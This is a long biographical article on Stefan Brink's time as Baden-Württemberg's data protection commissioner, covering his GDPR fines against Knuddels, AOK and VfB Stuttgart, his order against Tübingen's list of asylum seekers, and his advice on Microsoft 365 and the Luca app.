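# Stefan Brink: a career in German data protection

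## Legal training, Rhineland-Palatinate and election as State Commissioner

Stefan Brink (born 1966 in Kaiserslautern) is a German jurist who served as State Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information in Baden-Württemberg from 2017 to 2022. Since 2023 he has directed wida, a Berlin institute that studies the digitalisation of working life. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply on 25 May 2018 and gave him powers that none of his predecessors had held. By the time he left office, the news site Netzpolitik was describing him as combative and as one of Germany's most prominent data protection officials.

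### From the bench to data protection

Brink studied law in Mainz, Heidelberg, Dijon and Paris and took his doctorate at Speyer, a postgraduate university for public administration. His supervisor was Hans Herbert von Arnim, a constitutional lawyer known for his attacks on German party financing. Brink's thesis, *Über die richterliche Entscheidungsbegründung* (1999), examines the function and position of the reasons judges give for their decisions, and the method behind them.

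Brink worked in the research service of the Rhineland-Palatinate parliament, whose lawyers write opinions for its members, before becoming a judge. According to a CV for a conference in Basel, the Datenschutzbeauftragter Basel-Stadt's *Stefan Brink* (2023), he went from the research service to the administrative court in Koblenz, which hears disputes between citizens and public authorities, and then worked at the Federal Constitutional Court as research associate to Justice Reinhard Gaier. Gaier sat in the First Senate, one of the court's two chambers. In a 1983 ruling on a national census, the same senate had derived from the constitution a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that people may in principle decide who uses data about them. German data protection law has rested on that judgment ever since.

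Brink made data protection his profession in his early forties. In 2008 he joined the office of the Rhineland-Palatinate data protection commissioner as head of private-sector data protection, the department that monitored how companies and other private bodies handled personal data. From 2012 he was also the state's deputy commissioner for freedom of information, the public's right to see records that public bodies hold. He kept both jobs until the end of 2016. Neither the Basel CV nor *Stefan Brink*, the speaker profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), mentions a particular case from this period, and a department head in such an office acts in the commissioner's name anyway.

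Both CVs and the IxTheo library catalogue entry *Brink, Stefan 1966-* place Brink in Rhineland-Palatinate until 2016. Some short biographies mistakenly say he moved to Baden-Württemberg in 2008.

### The vote of 1 December 2016

In Baden-Württemberg, the state government proposes a commissioner and the state parliament elects one by a majority of all its members. Winfried Kretschmann, the state's Green premier, sent Brink's name to parliament on 22 November 2016. Nine days later, the members voted in secret and without debate, as their rules of procedure required. The official minutes, *Plenarprotokoll 16/20* of the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2016), record 108 votes for Brink, eleven against and six abstentions.

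Brink belonged to the liberal FDP, which was then in opposition in Stuttgart. He was formally nominated by the coalition government of the Greens and the Christian Democrats (CDU), though he is usually called the Greens' nominee. The coalition held 89 of the 143 seats, so at least 19 of his 108 votes came from outside it. Because the ballot was secret, it is not known who cast them. The minutes record applause from the Greens, CDU, FDP and right-wing AfD, but not the Social Democrats, when the chair read out the count, and from members of all groups when the chair congratulated him a moment later. As an FDP member who owed his office to a Green premier and part of the opposition, Brink at least had no obvious party to protect.

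Brink succeeded Jörg Klingbeil as State Commissioner. His six-year term began on 1 January 2017, according to *Die informationelle Selbstbestimmung und ihre Feinde*, in which the civil liberties association Humanistische Union announced a talk by him that year.

### Privacy and transparency in one office

The members had voted only on a data protection commissioner. Brink also became commissioner for freedom of information because the state's freedom of information act, in force since December 2015, gives that role to the data protection commissioner. The Federal Commissioner, a post that went to the law professor Moritz Hennemann in June 2026, also holds both titles.

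Data protection and freedom of information can apply to the same files, with one limiting disclosure and the other requiring it. If a citizen asks a town hall for its correspondence on a building permit, the papers will contain many other people's names, and somebody has to weigh the request against those people's privacy. An office that knows both laws can do this in one step. The worry is that a privacy regulator, whose staff and habits come mostly from data protection, will redact too readily. Brink had at least done both kinds of work before. In March 2017 he and the parliament's president, Muhterem Aras, jointly called data protection and freedom of information modern civil rights, according to *Landtagspräsidentin Aras zu Besuch beim Landesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2017), a press release from his authority, LfDI Baden-Württemberg (LfDI is its German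 abbreviation).

He gave a fuller account on 1 June 2017, when he reported to the parliament's standing committee. According to the committee's record, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ständigen Ausschusses* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2017), he defined freedom of information as access, without preconditions, to practically all official information, with exceptions such as security. Applicants did not have to give a reason. He expected the difficulty to be officials' mindset, because an administration that had assumed its work was secret now had to assume that it could show all of it. His office had received about 50 submissions on the subject in 2016 and twice as many in the first five months of 2017. Half of the enquiries came from public bodies, which asked whether they had to answer a request, what they could withhold and whether they could charge a fee. His office mediated when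 citizens and authorities could not agree.

Brink later wanted to go further than the act, under which authorities release information on request. In LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Mehr Transparenz wagen* (2020), he argued that authorities should publish their records online without being asked, so that the administration would have to deliver information instead of citizens having to fetch it.

### Independence and reach

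The GDPR requires every EU country to have at least one supervisory authority to enforce it. Germany has one for the federation and at least one for each of its sixteen states. The Federal Commissioner monitors federal authorities, according to the University of Freiburg's *Prof. Dr Moritz Hennemann has been elected the new Federal Commissioner* (2026). The state authorities supervise their state's public bodies, from ministries to town halls, and nearly all private companies there. Brink was therefore responsible for both a bakery in Karlsruhe and the Stuttgart police, although a separate EU directive and the state's own law govern police work instead of the GDPR.

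In 2017 the federal government wanted to stop the data protection authorities from inspecting how doctors, lawyers and tax advisers process data, citing professional secrecy. Brink told the committee that he seriously doubted EU law allowed this. He argued that the GDPR provides for full supervision and said he could see no clause that let a member state narrow it. He expected that only the European Court of Justice would settle the question.

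Because many authorities apply the same law, a company with branches in Mainz and Stuttgart may receive two different interpretations of it. The Data Protection Conference, in which the federal and state authorities meet, tries to prevent this, but it cannot force a member to adopt a common position. In April 2016, in Schwerin, the conference also urged lawmakers to pass an employee data protection act and to strengthen the authorities' powers.

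The GDPR requires supervisory authorities to act with complete independence and forbids them to take instructions from anyone, so no minister may tell a State Commissioner to investigate a company or leave a ministry alone. It also entitles them to the staff and money they need, which matters because the parliament that elects the commissioner also votes on the budget.

The protection that clause offers is now in dispute in Stuttgart. In May 2026 the state's new coalition of Greens and CDU announced that it would cut 40 percent of the commissioner's posts. It said that data protection supervision would be pooled and that the federation would take over market surveillance of AI systems, which means checking whether they comply with EU rules. Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, in *Baden-Württemberg* (2026), called the plan a breach of EU law and of the constitution. The association, which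 has campaigned for data protection since 1977, cited the GDPR's resources clause and a European Court of Justice judgment on independence. The judgment seems the weaker support, since it concerned Hungary's decision to end a commissioner's term early, not a budget. The resources clause is more relevant, but its reach depends on how much work actually leaves Stuttgart. The association has a strong case if the office loses the posts but still has to handle the same complaints.

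### What the GDPR changed in 2018

In March 2017, Brink said that data protection and his authority would be "reinvented" under the GDPR. He told the committee that it was probably the greatest upheaval the field had ever seen, but added that most of the principles were familiar because Germany had followed them for decades. The biggest change was in his powers to act when someone violated them.

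Until then his main tool against a public body was the formal objection. He would state that a ministry or municipality had broken the law, and the state government would have to reply but could carry on as before. It still replies under a parliamentary decision of 1987, according to the Ministerium für Inneres, Digitalisierung und Migration Baden-Württemberg's *Stellungnahme der Landesregierung zum 34. Tätigkeitsbericht*.

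Article 58 of the GDPR empowers every supervisory authority to demand information and enter premises. The authority can also give advice and warn a company or public body that a plan is likely to break the law. After a violation, it can reprimand the offender, order it to correct the problem, restrict or prohibit data processing, and impose a fine. These orders bind public bodies as well as companies, but German law largely exempts public bodies from the fines. Anyone who objects to an order can challenge it in an administrative court, the kind of court on which Brink had once sat.

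Brink told the committee that a state authority with so few posts affects the level of data protection in companies only very indirectly. He thought more depended on the data protection officers whom companies appoint from their own staff or hire from outside, and he was grateful that Germany had kept the duty to appoint them when most EU countries had not introduced one. He set up a unit for European questions because he expected companies to need a great deal of advice.

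In April 2018 the state government conceded in its bill to adapt state law to the GDPR, *Drucksache 16/3930* of the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2018), that the authority would still need more staff. Brink told the chamber of commerce magazine Wirtschaft im Südwesten that the authority received 5,047 complaints between 25 May 2018 and 31 July 2019, or some 350 a month. Before the GDPR a case had taken four to six weeks, but by the time of the interview his staff were running four to eight weeks behind.

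Fines changed the most. The old federal act normally capped them at €300,000, and in Baden-Württemberg the commissioner could not impose them himself because a regional authority in Karlsruhe handled the proceedings. From May 2018 Brink's office took over this work, and the maximum fine rose to €10 million or 2 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover for lesser breaches, and to €20 million or 4 percent for serious ones, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €40 million, which would equal its entire annual profit if its margin were 4 percent. Brink made this comparison with profit when he told the committee that such fines could threaten a company's existence.

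Bernhard Lasotta, a CDU member, interjected that the authority would then be financing itself. Brink replied that the money would go into the state budget. He did not rule out that a fraction might come back to his office as better funding, but that was not for him to decide.

He also told the members that he would have less freedom to let breaches go unpunished. The GDPR requires fines to be effective and dissuasive, and he expected Brussels to review an authority's decisions not to fine as well as the fines it imposed, and perhaps to send a case back. This was somewhat overstated, because the board of European supervisory authorities can overrule a single authority in cross-border disputes but not in purely local cases. In most of his cases in Baden-Württemberg, he would therefore choose between a warning, an order and a fine himself. He told the committee that fines of this size would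 have to be handled very cautiously.

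## Fining companies and officials under the GDPR

Brink told his staff to impose a fine only where even people critical of data protection would understand why. He described this rule to the standing committee of the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg in June 2019, according to the parliament's record. He said his office did not go looking for offences. Cases came to it from citizens, the police, public prosecutors and its own specialist departments.

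A fines unit, which started with two employees, handled the proceedings. It had much the same powers as a public prosecutor and could question witnesses or, with a court order, search premises. Unlike a prosecutor, it did not have to open a case, and it could close one without a fine. Its head, the judge Benjamin Bäßler, set out the criteria at a conference in October 2018. According to his *Bußgelder unter der DS-GVO* (2018), a fine became likely if the offender had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, if the data was sensitive or concerned many people, or if the offender traded in data or had broken the rules before. An offender who behaved well after the breach could avoid a fine altogether.

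### Knuddels

The first company to pay a fine was Knuddels, a chat and flirting site from Karlsruhe. Lawyers and journalists usually call the fine Germany's first under the GDPR, though Brink told the committee only that it was one of the first.

Hackers copied user data from the chat site Knuddels in July 2018. In September someone emailed the company to warn that the data was online, according to The Register's *'Cuddly' German chat app slacking on hashing given a good whacking* (2018). One file covered 8,000 members and another was much larger. Knuddels informed its users and, on 8 September, Brink's office. The office learned that Knuddels had stored passwords in plain text because the company disclosed its own failings (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2018).

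A website normally keeps only a hash of each password, a scrambled value from which the original is hard to recover. Knuddels had kept the originals for a filter that stopped users from sending their passwords to other people. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security that matches the risk and lists encryption among the possible measures. The office found that Knuddels had knowingly breached this duty, and on 21 November 2018 it fined the company €20,000 and charged a fee of €1,000.

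Published counts of the stolen data differ widely. Brink's office spoke of about 330,000 users. Security Affairs, citing Spiegel Online, reported that the company counted around 808,000 email addresses and 1,872,000 pseudonyms and passwords. *Knuddels Data Breach*, an entry in Have I Been Pwned, a public register of hacked accounts, lists 808,300 accounts, which matches the company's count of email addresses. The company's two figures are compatible, because one person can use several pseudonyms and some accounts may have had no email address. Brink's office never published how it calculated its much lower figure.

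The office kept the fine down because Knuddels had been open about its mistakes, had followed the office's instructions willingly and had modernised its security within weeks. It also considered the total cost to the company, which was a six-figure sum including the security work. In an article co-written by Isabelle Brams, Knuddels's lawyers at Latham & Watkins name two more factors from the penalty notice: the company had not profited from the breach or meant to, and no one had objected to its data processing before.

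The office fined Knuddels under Article 83(4), which covers breaches of Article 32 and carries the lower of the GDPR's two ceilings for fines. That ceiling is €10 million, or 2 percent of turnover for companies that turn over more than €500 million. Knuddels paid 0.2 percent of the €10 million maximum. Brams and a law-firm commentary on JD Supra both cite only the higher ceiling, which does not apply to breaches of Article 32.

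Careless handling of data can also violate Article 5, which carries the higher maximum fine. The office relied on Article 5 in April 2019, when it fined a medium-sized financial firm €80,000. According to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *35. Tätigkeitsbericht 2019* (2020), the firm had put documents about two customers in the ordinary waste paper, where a neighbour found them. The firm paid four times as much as Knuddels, although it had exposed the data of only two people.

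### The argument over low fines

When he announced the Knuddels fine, Brink said that better protection for users was what counted in the end, and that his office had no interest in competing for the highest possible fines.

"That's nothing!" was the verdict of Nicole Lorenz, writing for the security company Avira, in a passage that Dissent (2018) republished in *German flirting network gets fined 20,000€ for leaking user information*. Lorenz wrongly attributed the fine to a court, but the objection is a serious one and economists have a formula for it. In the simplest model described by Martin, Bile and colleagues, in *Das Sanktionsregime der Datenschutz-Grundverordnung*, a company breaks the law as long as

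G > S × P

where G is the extra profit from the breach, S the penalty and P the probability that the authorities discover and punish it. If a company expects a fine of €20,000 and puts the risk at 10 percent, the expected penalty is €2,000. Almost any saving on security would be larger. A fuller version of the model adds other costs of being caught, such as legal fees and lost customers, each weighted by its own probability.

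Brink's office pointed to Knuddels's other costs. The breach cost the company a six-figure sum, so at least €100,000, and the fine was at most a fifth of that. The argument is weak for the security work, because Knuddels should have paid for much of it earlier. A competitor that had paid for such work on time would have received no credit for it.

A better defence of the mild fine is that Knuddels had reported the hack and disclosed that it had stored passwords in plain text. A very heavy fine would have given the next company good reason to say as little as possible.

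Martin and colleagues also called the fine rather mild, but they doubt that managers calculate in this way. The studies they review come mostly from environmental, workplace and consumer law. In these studies, managers often misjudged legal risks, and those at large plants tended to fear reputational damage more than penalties. It is uncertain whether the same holds for data protection, because researchers had hardly studied the question in that field.

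Brink told the committee that two in three companies were now visibly trying to comply, compared with a third at most under the old law, and he credited the prospect of exorbitant fines. These figures were his own estimates, not survey results. His view that the threat worked is also in tension with his practice. In LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *34. Datenschutz-Tätigkeitsbericht* (2019), he summed up the European message to companies as a warning that any breach would cost them a full year's profit, but the chapter on fines committed his office to using the upper range only in exceptional cases. The Knuddels case also gave companies that had acted out of fear reason to think the risk was smaller than they had assumed.

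### A police officer's private search

On 9 May 2019 the office fined a police officer €1,400. He had used his police login to look up the owner of a car, a woman he had met by chance. He then used her details to get her phone numbers from the Federal Network Agency, the telecommunications regulator, and called her mobile. She had not consented, and he had no official reason to call.

The office held that the exemption of public bodies from fines did not protect him. He had acted purely for private purposes, so his police force was not responsible, and he was not a public body himself (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2019). The case fell under Article 83(5), which allows fines of up to €20 million. The office set the fine far below that limit because this was a first offence with a single victim. The fine was final by mid-June.

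The result is a little odd, because if the officer had run the same unlawful search for his superiors, the exemption would probably have applied and nobody would have been fined. But the office has continued this approach since Brink left. In March 2025 it fined another officer €3,500 for searching the police database to rate women's beauty, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Police Officer*.

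### AOK Baden-Württemberg

A year after the police case, the office fined AOK Baden-Württemberg, a statutory health insurer, €1,240,000. Between 2015 and 2019, AOK had run prize draws and collected entrants' contact details and insurance membership. It had internal guidelines and staff training intended to ensure that it sent advertising only to entrants who had agreed. These measures were not effective enough, and AOK used the data of more than 500 people without their consent. An internal whistleblower alerted the authority, according to Heuking's *Data processing errors in prize draws by AOK Baden-Württemberg* (2020).

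The AOK fine came to roughly €2,500 per person affected, compared with six cents for each of the 330,000 Knuddels users. This comparison is of limited use because the office fined AOK for inadequate safeguards, not for each advertisement. As in the Knuddels case, it relied on Article 32 and the lower maximum fine in Article 83(4).

AOK had also cooperated. When the allegation became known, it stopped all its sales activities, set up a task force and revised its consent forms and internal controls. LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2020) counted this in its favour. The office considered the insurer's size and importance, but it also wanted to avoid endangering AOK's statutory task of looking after its members' health, especially during the pandemic.

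In October 2019 the Data Protection Conference published a method for calculating company fines, which Brink's fines unit had developed with the Federal Commissioner's office and the authorities of Berlin and Hesse. An authority sets a base amount according to the company's size class, which depends on turnover. It multiplies this amount by a factor for the gravity of the breach and adjusts the result to the circumstances, including the company's profits. The conference decided against fixed fines because a sum that would hurt a small firm would mean little to a large one. Brink's office did not say whether it had used the method for AOK.

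The office also did not explain why it could fine AOK. Statutory health insurers are bodies under public law, and the office had cited the exemption for public bodies a year earlier. The most likely reason is that AOK competes with other insurers for members and was advertising as a business would.

This time the criticism came from the other side. The law firm Freshfields, in *1.2m fine in Germany for failure to implement appropriate TOMs*, saw the case as part of a European pattern of high fines for sometimes relatively minor security failings. *Newsletter Datenschutz Juli 2020* (2020), from the law firm Loschelder, said the real reason for the amount was the insurer's inadequate processes, and reported that the fine was said to be final. Brink again denied seeking especially high fines. The fine still ranks seventh among the 117 German fines listed in GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Allgemeine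 Ortskrankenkasse ("AOK") (health insurance company)*.

### VfB Stuttgart

The case of the football club VfB Stuttgart began with reporting by the sports magazine Kicker. At a meeting in June 2017, the club's members were to decide whether to move the professional football team into a separate company. Before the meeting, according to Loschelder (2021), senior staff had sent third parties members' data, including phone numbers, email addresses and information on who had attended earlier meetings.

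Brink's office examined the handling of data around that meeting, as well as transfers to an outside contractor in 2018. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Datenschutzüberprüfung beim VfB Stuttgart 1893 e.V. und VfB Stuttgart 1893 AG* (2021) records that the office opened fine proceedings against the company on 3 February 2021. Five weeks later, it fined the company €300,000. Associated Press (2021) reported the fine as a penalty for misusing members' data, but the legal ground was narrower, a negligent breach of accountability under Article 5(2), the duty to be able to prove compliance with the GDPR's principles.

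The age of the case limited what the office could do. The 2017 transfers took place before the GDPR applied, and Kroet (2021), in *Stuttgart football club to see data protection penalty by end of February*, expected a lower fine for that reason. Such offences also lapse after three years, so those from June 2017 lapsed in June 2020. Brink conceded in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Bußgeldverfahren gegen VfB Stuttgart 1893 AG endet mit der Verhängung eines Bußgeldes* (2021) that limitation periods had prevented his office from fully investigating everything under public discussion.

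He nevertheless called the agreed outcome convincing. VfB had hired outside investigators and promised to reorganise its data protection. It would also support a project that teaches data protection in schools and teach the subject to its own youth teams, from the under-10s to the under-21s. In October 2021 it gave the school project a section on its website and announced a series of videos, according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Datenschutz geht zur Schule* (2021). This was useful publicity for data protection, but it remained partly unclear who had done what in 2017.

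### PimEyes

PimEyes, whose website lets anyone upload a photograph of a face and see where else that face appears online, had no local reputation to protect. Brink had already named the service in July 2020, when he called for a halt to facial recognition in Europe (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, *Gesichtserkennung in Europa aussetzen!*, 2020).

On 26 May 2021 Brink opened proceedings against PimEyes and gave the company four weeks to answer a long list of questions, including what legal basis it had for storing and processing the data. The GDPR generally forbids the use of biometric data to identify people. Brink warned that strangers could photograph someone at a demonstration or outside a place of worship and then find out who it was. PimEyes had started in Poland but now gave an address in the Seychelles. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Gesichtserkennung* (2021) argued that the Stuttgart office could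 act itself, rather than leave the case to an authority in another EU country, because PimEyes named no establishment in Europe.

PimEyes's response was dated 1 November 2022, more than 16 months after the deadline. The company said that it processed only publicly available images and could not assign them to identifiable people. Brink's office then opened fine proceedings in the last weeks of his term, as CEDPO's *Data Protection Weekly 51/2022* (2022) reported that December. No fine or other outcome has become public.

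Hamburg's authority received a complaint about PimEyes in 2020 and closed the case in November 2025 because enforcement might not be possible, according to Biometric Update's *German govt retries pitch to let police use facial recognition*. The privacy organisation noyb is now backing a lawsuit to make the authority reopen the case. In noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*, the plaintiff's lawyer, Jonas Breyer, accuses the authority of inviting calculated breaches of the law. Over five years, PimEyes had claimed to be in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize, and the authority now places it in Dubai.

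### The less prominent cases

Most of the office's fines were much smaller than these. Between January and October 2019 the fines unit opened 196 new cases and imposed 19 fines worth €242,140 in total. Two fines made up €180,000 of that, the one for the customer documents in the waste paper and one of €100,000 against a food business whose job applicants' files anyone could find through Google. The other 17 averaged less than €3,700. The unit closed many cases without a fine because the offender had cooperated and quickly fixed the problem.

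Knuddels, AOK and VfB fit that approach, since all three cooperated, as the office said when it announced their fines. It is impossible to tell how much cooperation reduced the fines, because the office did not publish what it would otherwise have charged. There are also too few cases to show whether mild fines made other companies more or less careful. Courts apparently did not review the office's reasoning in at least three of the cases, because the police officer's fine became final within weeks, AOK's reportedly did too, and VfB had agreed to its fine.

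## Checking the state and advising the public, 2017 to 2022

Brink could not fine ministries, schools or town halls, but he could advise them in private, criticise them in public or, from May 2018, order them to stop a practice. Officials can ignore advice, though they usually keep talking to the regulator after receiving it. An order is binding, but it may make them slower to ask for help next time.

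His staff also had too little time. Besides the 5,047 complaints from the GDPR's first 14 months, they had to handle requests for advice from ministries, companies and clubs. In LfDI Baden-Württemberg's annual report for 2019, Brink wrote that the office could advise well or inspect well, but not do both at once. His staff had mostly advised in 2018. In 2019 they inspected more and advised less. Citizens still waited too long for answers, and a round of checks on notaries ran into 2020. Even so, Brink counted his office among the best equipped in Germany and Europe.

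### Toll data and the interior minister

In June 2017 Brink argued publicly with Thomas Strobl, the state's CDU interior minister, about data from Germany's lorry toll. Federal law allowed the data to be used only for the toll. Strobl wanted investigators to be able to use them too, and reports quoted him as saying that data protection must not become an "accomplice" in capital crimes.

Strobl was asking for a change in federal law, so Brink had nothing to prohibit. He replied with a press release, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Für eine offene und sachliche Debatte zum Datenschutz* (2017). He wrote that the Bundestag had restricted the data on the advice of data protection officials, and only after the federal government had expressly promised not to use them for policing. He added that anyone who wanted to modify that promise should speak to the Bundestag and the government. He conceded that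 more data could help the police, but asked whether the gain was worth everyone's loss of freedom. He said he was sure that the minister had not meant to equate data protection officials with murderers.

Brink was right about who had to decide. He said less about the harder question of why investigators should not see a lorry's movements in a murder case even if a judge agreed. In his reply, he did not make the common argument that parliaments tend to extend such exceptions to lesser crimes.

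### The Tübingen list

Tübingen's city administration kept a list of asylum seekers it considered potentially violent. Mayor Boris Palmer, a member of the Greens at the time, called it a "structured exchange of information", while critics called it the "list of the conspicuous".

Palmer described the information exchange in a letter to Strobl in October 2019. The police told the city about offences by asylum seekers assigned to Tübingen. City staff looked for signs of violence and recorded them in a file, and social workers added incidents from the city's hostels. Employees could then avoid meeting these people alone, and the city had evidence if someone went to court to challenge a transfer to another hostel. In *Strukturierter Informationsaustausch über gewaltbereite Asylbewerber*, Palmer argued that he owed his employees this protection. He cited an asylum seeker's murder of a social welfare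 official in Dornbirn, Austria.

His case rested largely on crime statistics. About 50,000 repeat offenders, roughly 3 percent of the refugees who had arrived since 2014, accounted for two thirds of the offences in which refugees were suspects. Two months earlier, in a letter to refugee volunteers from Universitätsstadt Tübingen (2019), he had put the group at about 5 percent. He wrote that a man suspected of a recent killing with a sword in Stuttgart would have been on Tübingen's list, but conceded that being on it would not have prevented the killing.

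Brink's office learned of the list from the press and sent the city a long set of questions. It could see only one possible legal basis, a clause in the state data protection act that lets an authority reuse data if it needs them to avert serious harm to another person's rights. The office therefore asked for concrete signs that the people listed had ever threatened or troubled city employees, and the city answered with statistics on reoffending.

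Palmer complained to Strobl that the office only asked more questions, many of them copied from refugee activists. He wrote that the city would need psychological reports to justify each entry, and that he could protect his staff only after someone had attacked them. The complaint about psychological reports seems exaggerated, because the city could have checked its own files for earlier incidents without a psychologist. The complaint about protecting staff is stronger, because a man who had stabbed a stranger might well be dangerous to a social worker he had never met.

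On 30 September 2020 Brink prohibited the city of Tübingen from entering police information in its list of "auffällige" (conspicuous) asylum seekers and ordered it to delete what it had already entered. It was his first such order against a municipality. The police had supplied the information for decisions under immigration law, and he held that the city needed an explicit legal basis to use it in a warning list. The city had also not shown a concrete danger to its staff, and it listed people on suspicion, before any prosecutor or court had examined the allegations. In LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörde untersagt Stadt Tübingen Liste der „auffälligen“ Asylbewerber* (2020), Brink said he had rarely met an authority so unwilling to answer him. Some of the promised files were still missing after a year and a half of dispute.

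Strobl's ministry disagreed with Brink's reading of the law and had told him in August that no narrow restriction applied to the police data. After the order, Strobl wrote to Palmer that he had to accept Brink's view, because the commissioner was independent and the law ruled out any influence on his work. The letter, Innenministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Strukturierter Informationsaustausch über gewaltbereite Asylbewerber* (2020), also promised Palmer political support. In a second letter from the ministry, Strobl asked Horst Seehofer, the federal interior minister, to consider widening the permitted uses so that social services could also receive the data. As with the toll data, this required a change in federal law.

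### Advice on a bill and on Microsoft 365

Brink's advice changed at least one state law. A bill would have let court staff who work outside the building, such as bailiffs, secretly record sound whenever they were in unspecified danger. Brink objected strongly. The act that came into force in June 2019 allows recordings only when there is an urgent danger to life, health or freedom. Staff may record secretly only if telling the other person would defeat the purpose.

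His advice on Microsoft 365 was more contentious. The education ministry wanted to include Microsoft's online office software in a digital platform for schools and asked Brink to advise on a trial, which ran until spring 2021. The ministry and Microsoft had prepared a restricted version in which they switched off the most worrying functions as far as they could, including the collection of diagnostic data, and gave accounts to teachers but not to pupils.

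Parliament had recently paid for a test laboratory, so Brink's staff could measure what the software actually sent. Even simple tests in February 2021 showed connections to more than 250 hosts, according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Kursorische, technisch-organisatorische Prüfung von Microsoft Office 365* (2021). A large cloud service may need many servers, so the number alone proves little. But the schools, which were legally responsible, could not find out which personal data Microsoft processed or why, so they could not prove that it processed only what was necessary. Brink's office saw no legal basis for some transfers to Microsoft, including some to places outside the EU.

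Brink called the risk "unacceptably high" and advised against the tested version. He gave weight to the fact that most pupils are minors who have to attend school and so cannot avoid the software. He did not rule out that another version could be lawful. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Bildungsplattform BW* (2021) recommended tools that the state ran itself, such as Moodle, a learning platform, and BigBlueButton, a video conferencing system. Because he had acted as an adviser, Brink issued no prohibition. He promised that before the summer holidays he would not inspect schools on his own initiative with a view to banning products, but said he would pursue complaints vigorously from the new school year.

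The ministry followed his advice and looked for another product, but many schools had adopted Microsoft 365 during the pandemic, with the ministry's support. In April 2022 Brink announced that he would write to about 40 of them. They had to offer alternatives by the summer holidays, and from the next school year they had to stop using the service or prove they were using it lawfully, according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *LfDI erwartet von Schulen, dass sie Schüler_innen bis zu den Sommerferien 2022* (2022).

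The education ministry told head teachers that Brink had picked these schools because of complaints. Under an agreement with the ministry, he would otherwise leave a school alone until the state could offer a complete replacement. Kultusministerium Baden-Württemberg's *MS365 im Einsatz an öffentlichen Schulen in Baden-Württemberg* (2022) added that schools could still use Office programs installed on their own computers if no personal data reached the cloud. The agreement spared schools a sudden change, but it made a pupil's protection depend on whether somebody at the school had complained.

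In November 2022 the Data Protection Conference reached a similar view for the whole country. It concluded that the data protection terms Microsoft supplied were not enough for organisations to prove that they were using Microsoft 365 lawfully, according to *Richtungsweisende Bewertung der Datenschutzkonferenz zu Microsoft 365* (2022), a press release from Thuringia's data protection commissioner.

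### Leaving Twitter

Brink applied the same reasoning about responsibility to himself, and on 30 December 2019 he announced that he was leaving Twitter. His office had been on the platform since November 2017 and said it was the only German data protection authority with an official account there. It had posted about 3,000 tweets and had some 5,500 followers.

His decision followed from two judgments about Facebook pages. In June 2018 the European Court of Justice held that an organisation that runs such a page shares responsibility for data protection with Facebook. The two therefore need an agreement on who does what, and Brink knew of none that met the GDPR's requirements. On 11 September 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled in case 6 C 15.18 that a regulator may act against the page's operator without first proceeding against the platform, if that is the more effective way to end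 a violation.

Ireland's authority was responsible for Facebook and Twitter, and in Brink's view it had not taken effective action against either. Other authorities could now put pressure on the platforms through the organisations that used them, which Brink called regulating "around the corner". He admitted that this was not pretty and that some might call it hostage-taking. If he might soon have to order a ministry to close its account, he could hardly keep his own. In his farewell tweet, which Projekt29 reproduced, he wrote that a regulator could "therefore no longer be a user". He planned to delete the account on 31 January 2020, after a last conversation with Twitter about a joint agreement.

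The court had not required any of this. In a case about a Facebook page, it had decided whom a regulator may pursue, not which services a regulator may use. Brink extended the reasoning to Twitter because the platforms worked in similar ways and made their money from users' data. He acknowledged that lawyers had disputed this step. His position was consistent but came late by his own standards, because he believed Facebook pages had been formally unlawful since mid-2018 and had kept tweeting for another year and a half.

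One objection to leaving Twitter is that a regulator loses his audience there. People who know little about data protection are more likely to come across it on a large platform than on a regulator's website. Brink felt this loss, as he estimated that his tweets had reached several million users in two years. He named Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, as a lawful alternative, but said that it lacked reach. To make up for the loss, he planned a podcast, a stronger newsletter and perhaps a daily email service. His office was on Mastodon by December 2021, and LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Wege aus der Pandemie* (2021) gave its address there.

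In March 2022 Brink called on the state's highest authorities to start using a lawful alternative to Facebook and similar services if they did not already have one. He made the appeal in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Es wird eng für gewerbliche Social-Media-Produkte* (2022).

A later case has cast doubt on the legal premise. In 2023 the Federal Commissioner prohibited the federal government's Facebook page. The Cologne administrative court annulled that order in July 2025, according to BfDI's *Judgment issued in fan pages case* (2025). BfDI's *Fan page proceedings go into the next round* (2025) reported that August that the Federal Commissioner had appealed to the higher court in Münster. If the annulment stands, regulators will find it harder to act against public bodies for what happens on a platform. The prospect of such action had led Brink to leave.

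### The pandemic and the Luca app

During the pandemic, Brink described data protection as one of several freedoms that the state was restricting to protect life and health. He said in a press release from LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021) that finding a reasonable balance was part of his job. His staff advised ministries on the Covid regulations, explained the rules to companies and handled citizens' complaints.

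The regulations required restaurants and event organisers to record their guests' contact details, so that health offices could trace infections. Many used paper lists, but other guests could read them, and people gave false names. Luca, an app from the Berlin company culture4life, was meant to replace the paper lists. A guest scanned a code at the door, and the app linked the visit to the guest's encrypted contact details. The health office could read the details only after the restaurant released them.

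On 17 February 2021 Brink endorsed the Luca app "with full conviction". He said it met his office's high standards and could help the country avoid further lockdowns. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *LfDI Stefan Brink unterstützt die Nutzung der „luca“-App gegen Corona* (2021) stated that Luca stored data and contacts on the user's own phone. This was misleading at best, because according to the opinion his office sent to the state government two weeks later, the company stored the contact details and visit records in encrypted form.

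The opinion (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2021) recommended Luca and found no serious defects, but was more cautious than the endorsement. The technical test was cursory and could not replace a full security audit. An automatic scan had flagged four potentially serious weaknesses that someone still had to check by hand. The app also passed on email addresses, which the state's rules did not require. Brink's staff had advised the company since January, so by March they were assessing a product they had helped to improve. The company had already removed Google's analytics software from its website after talking to them, and they urged it to publish the source code.

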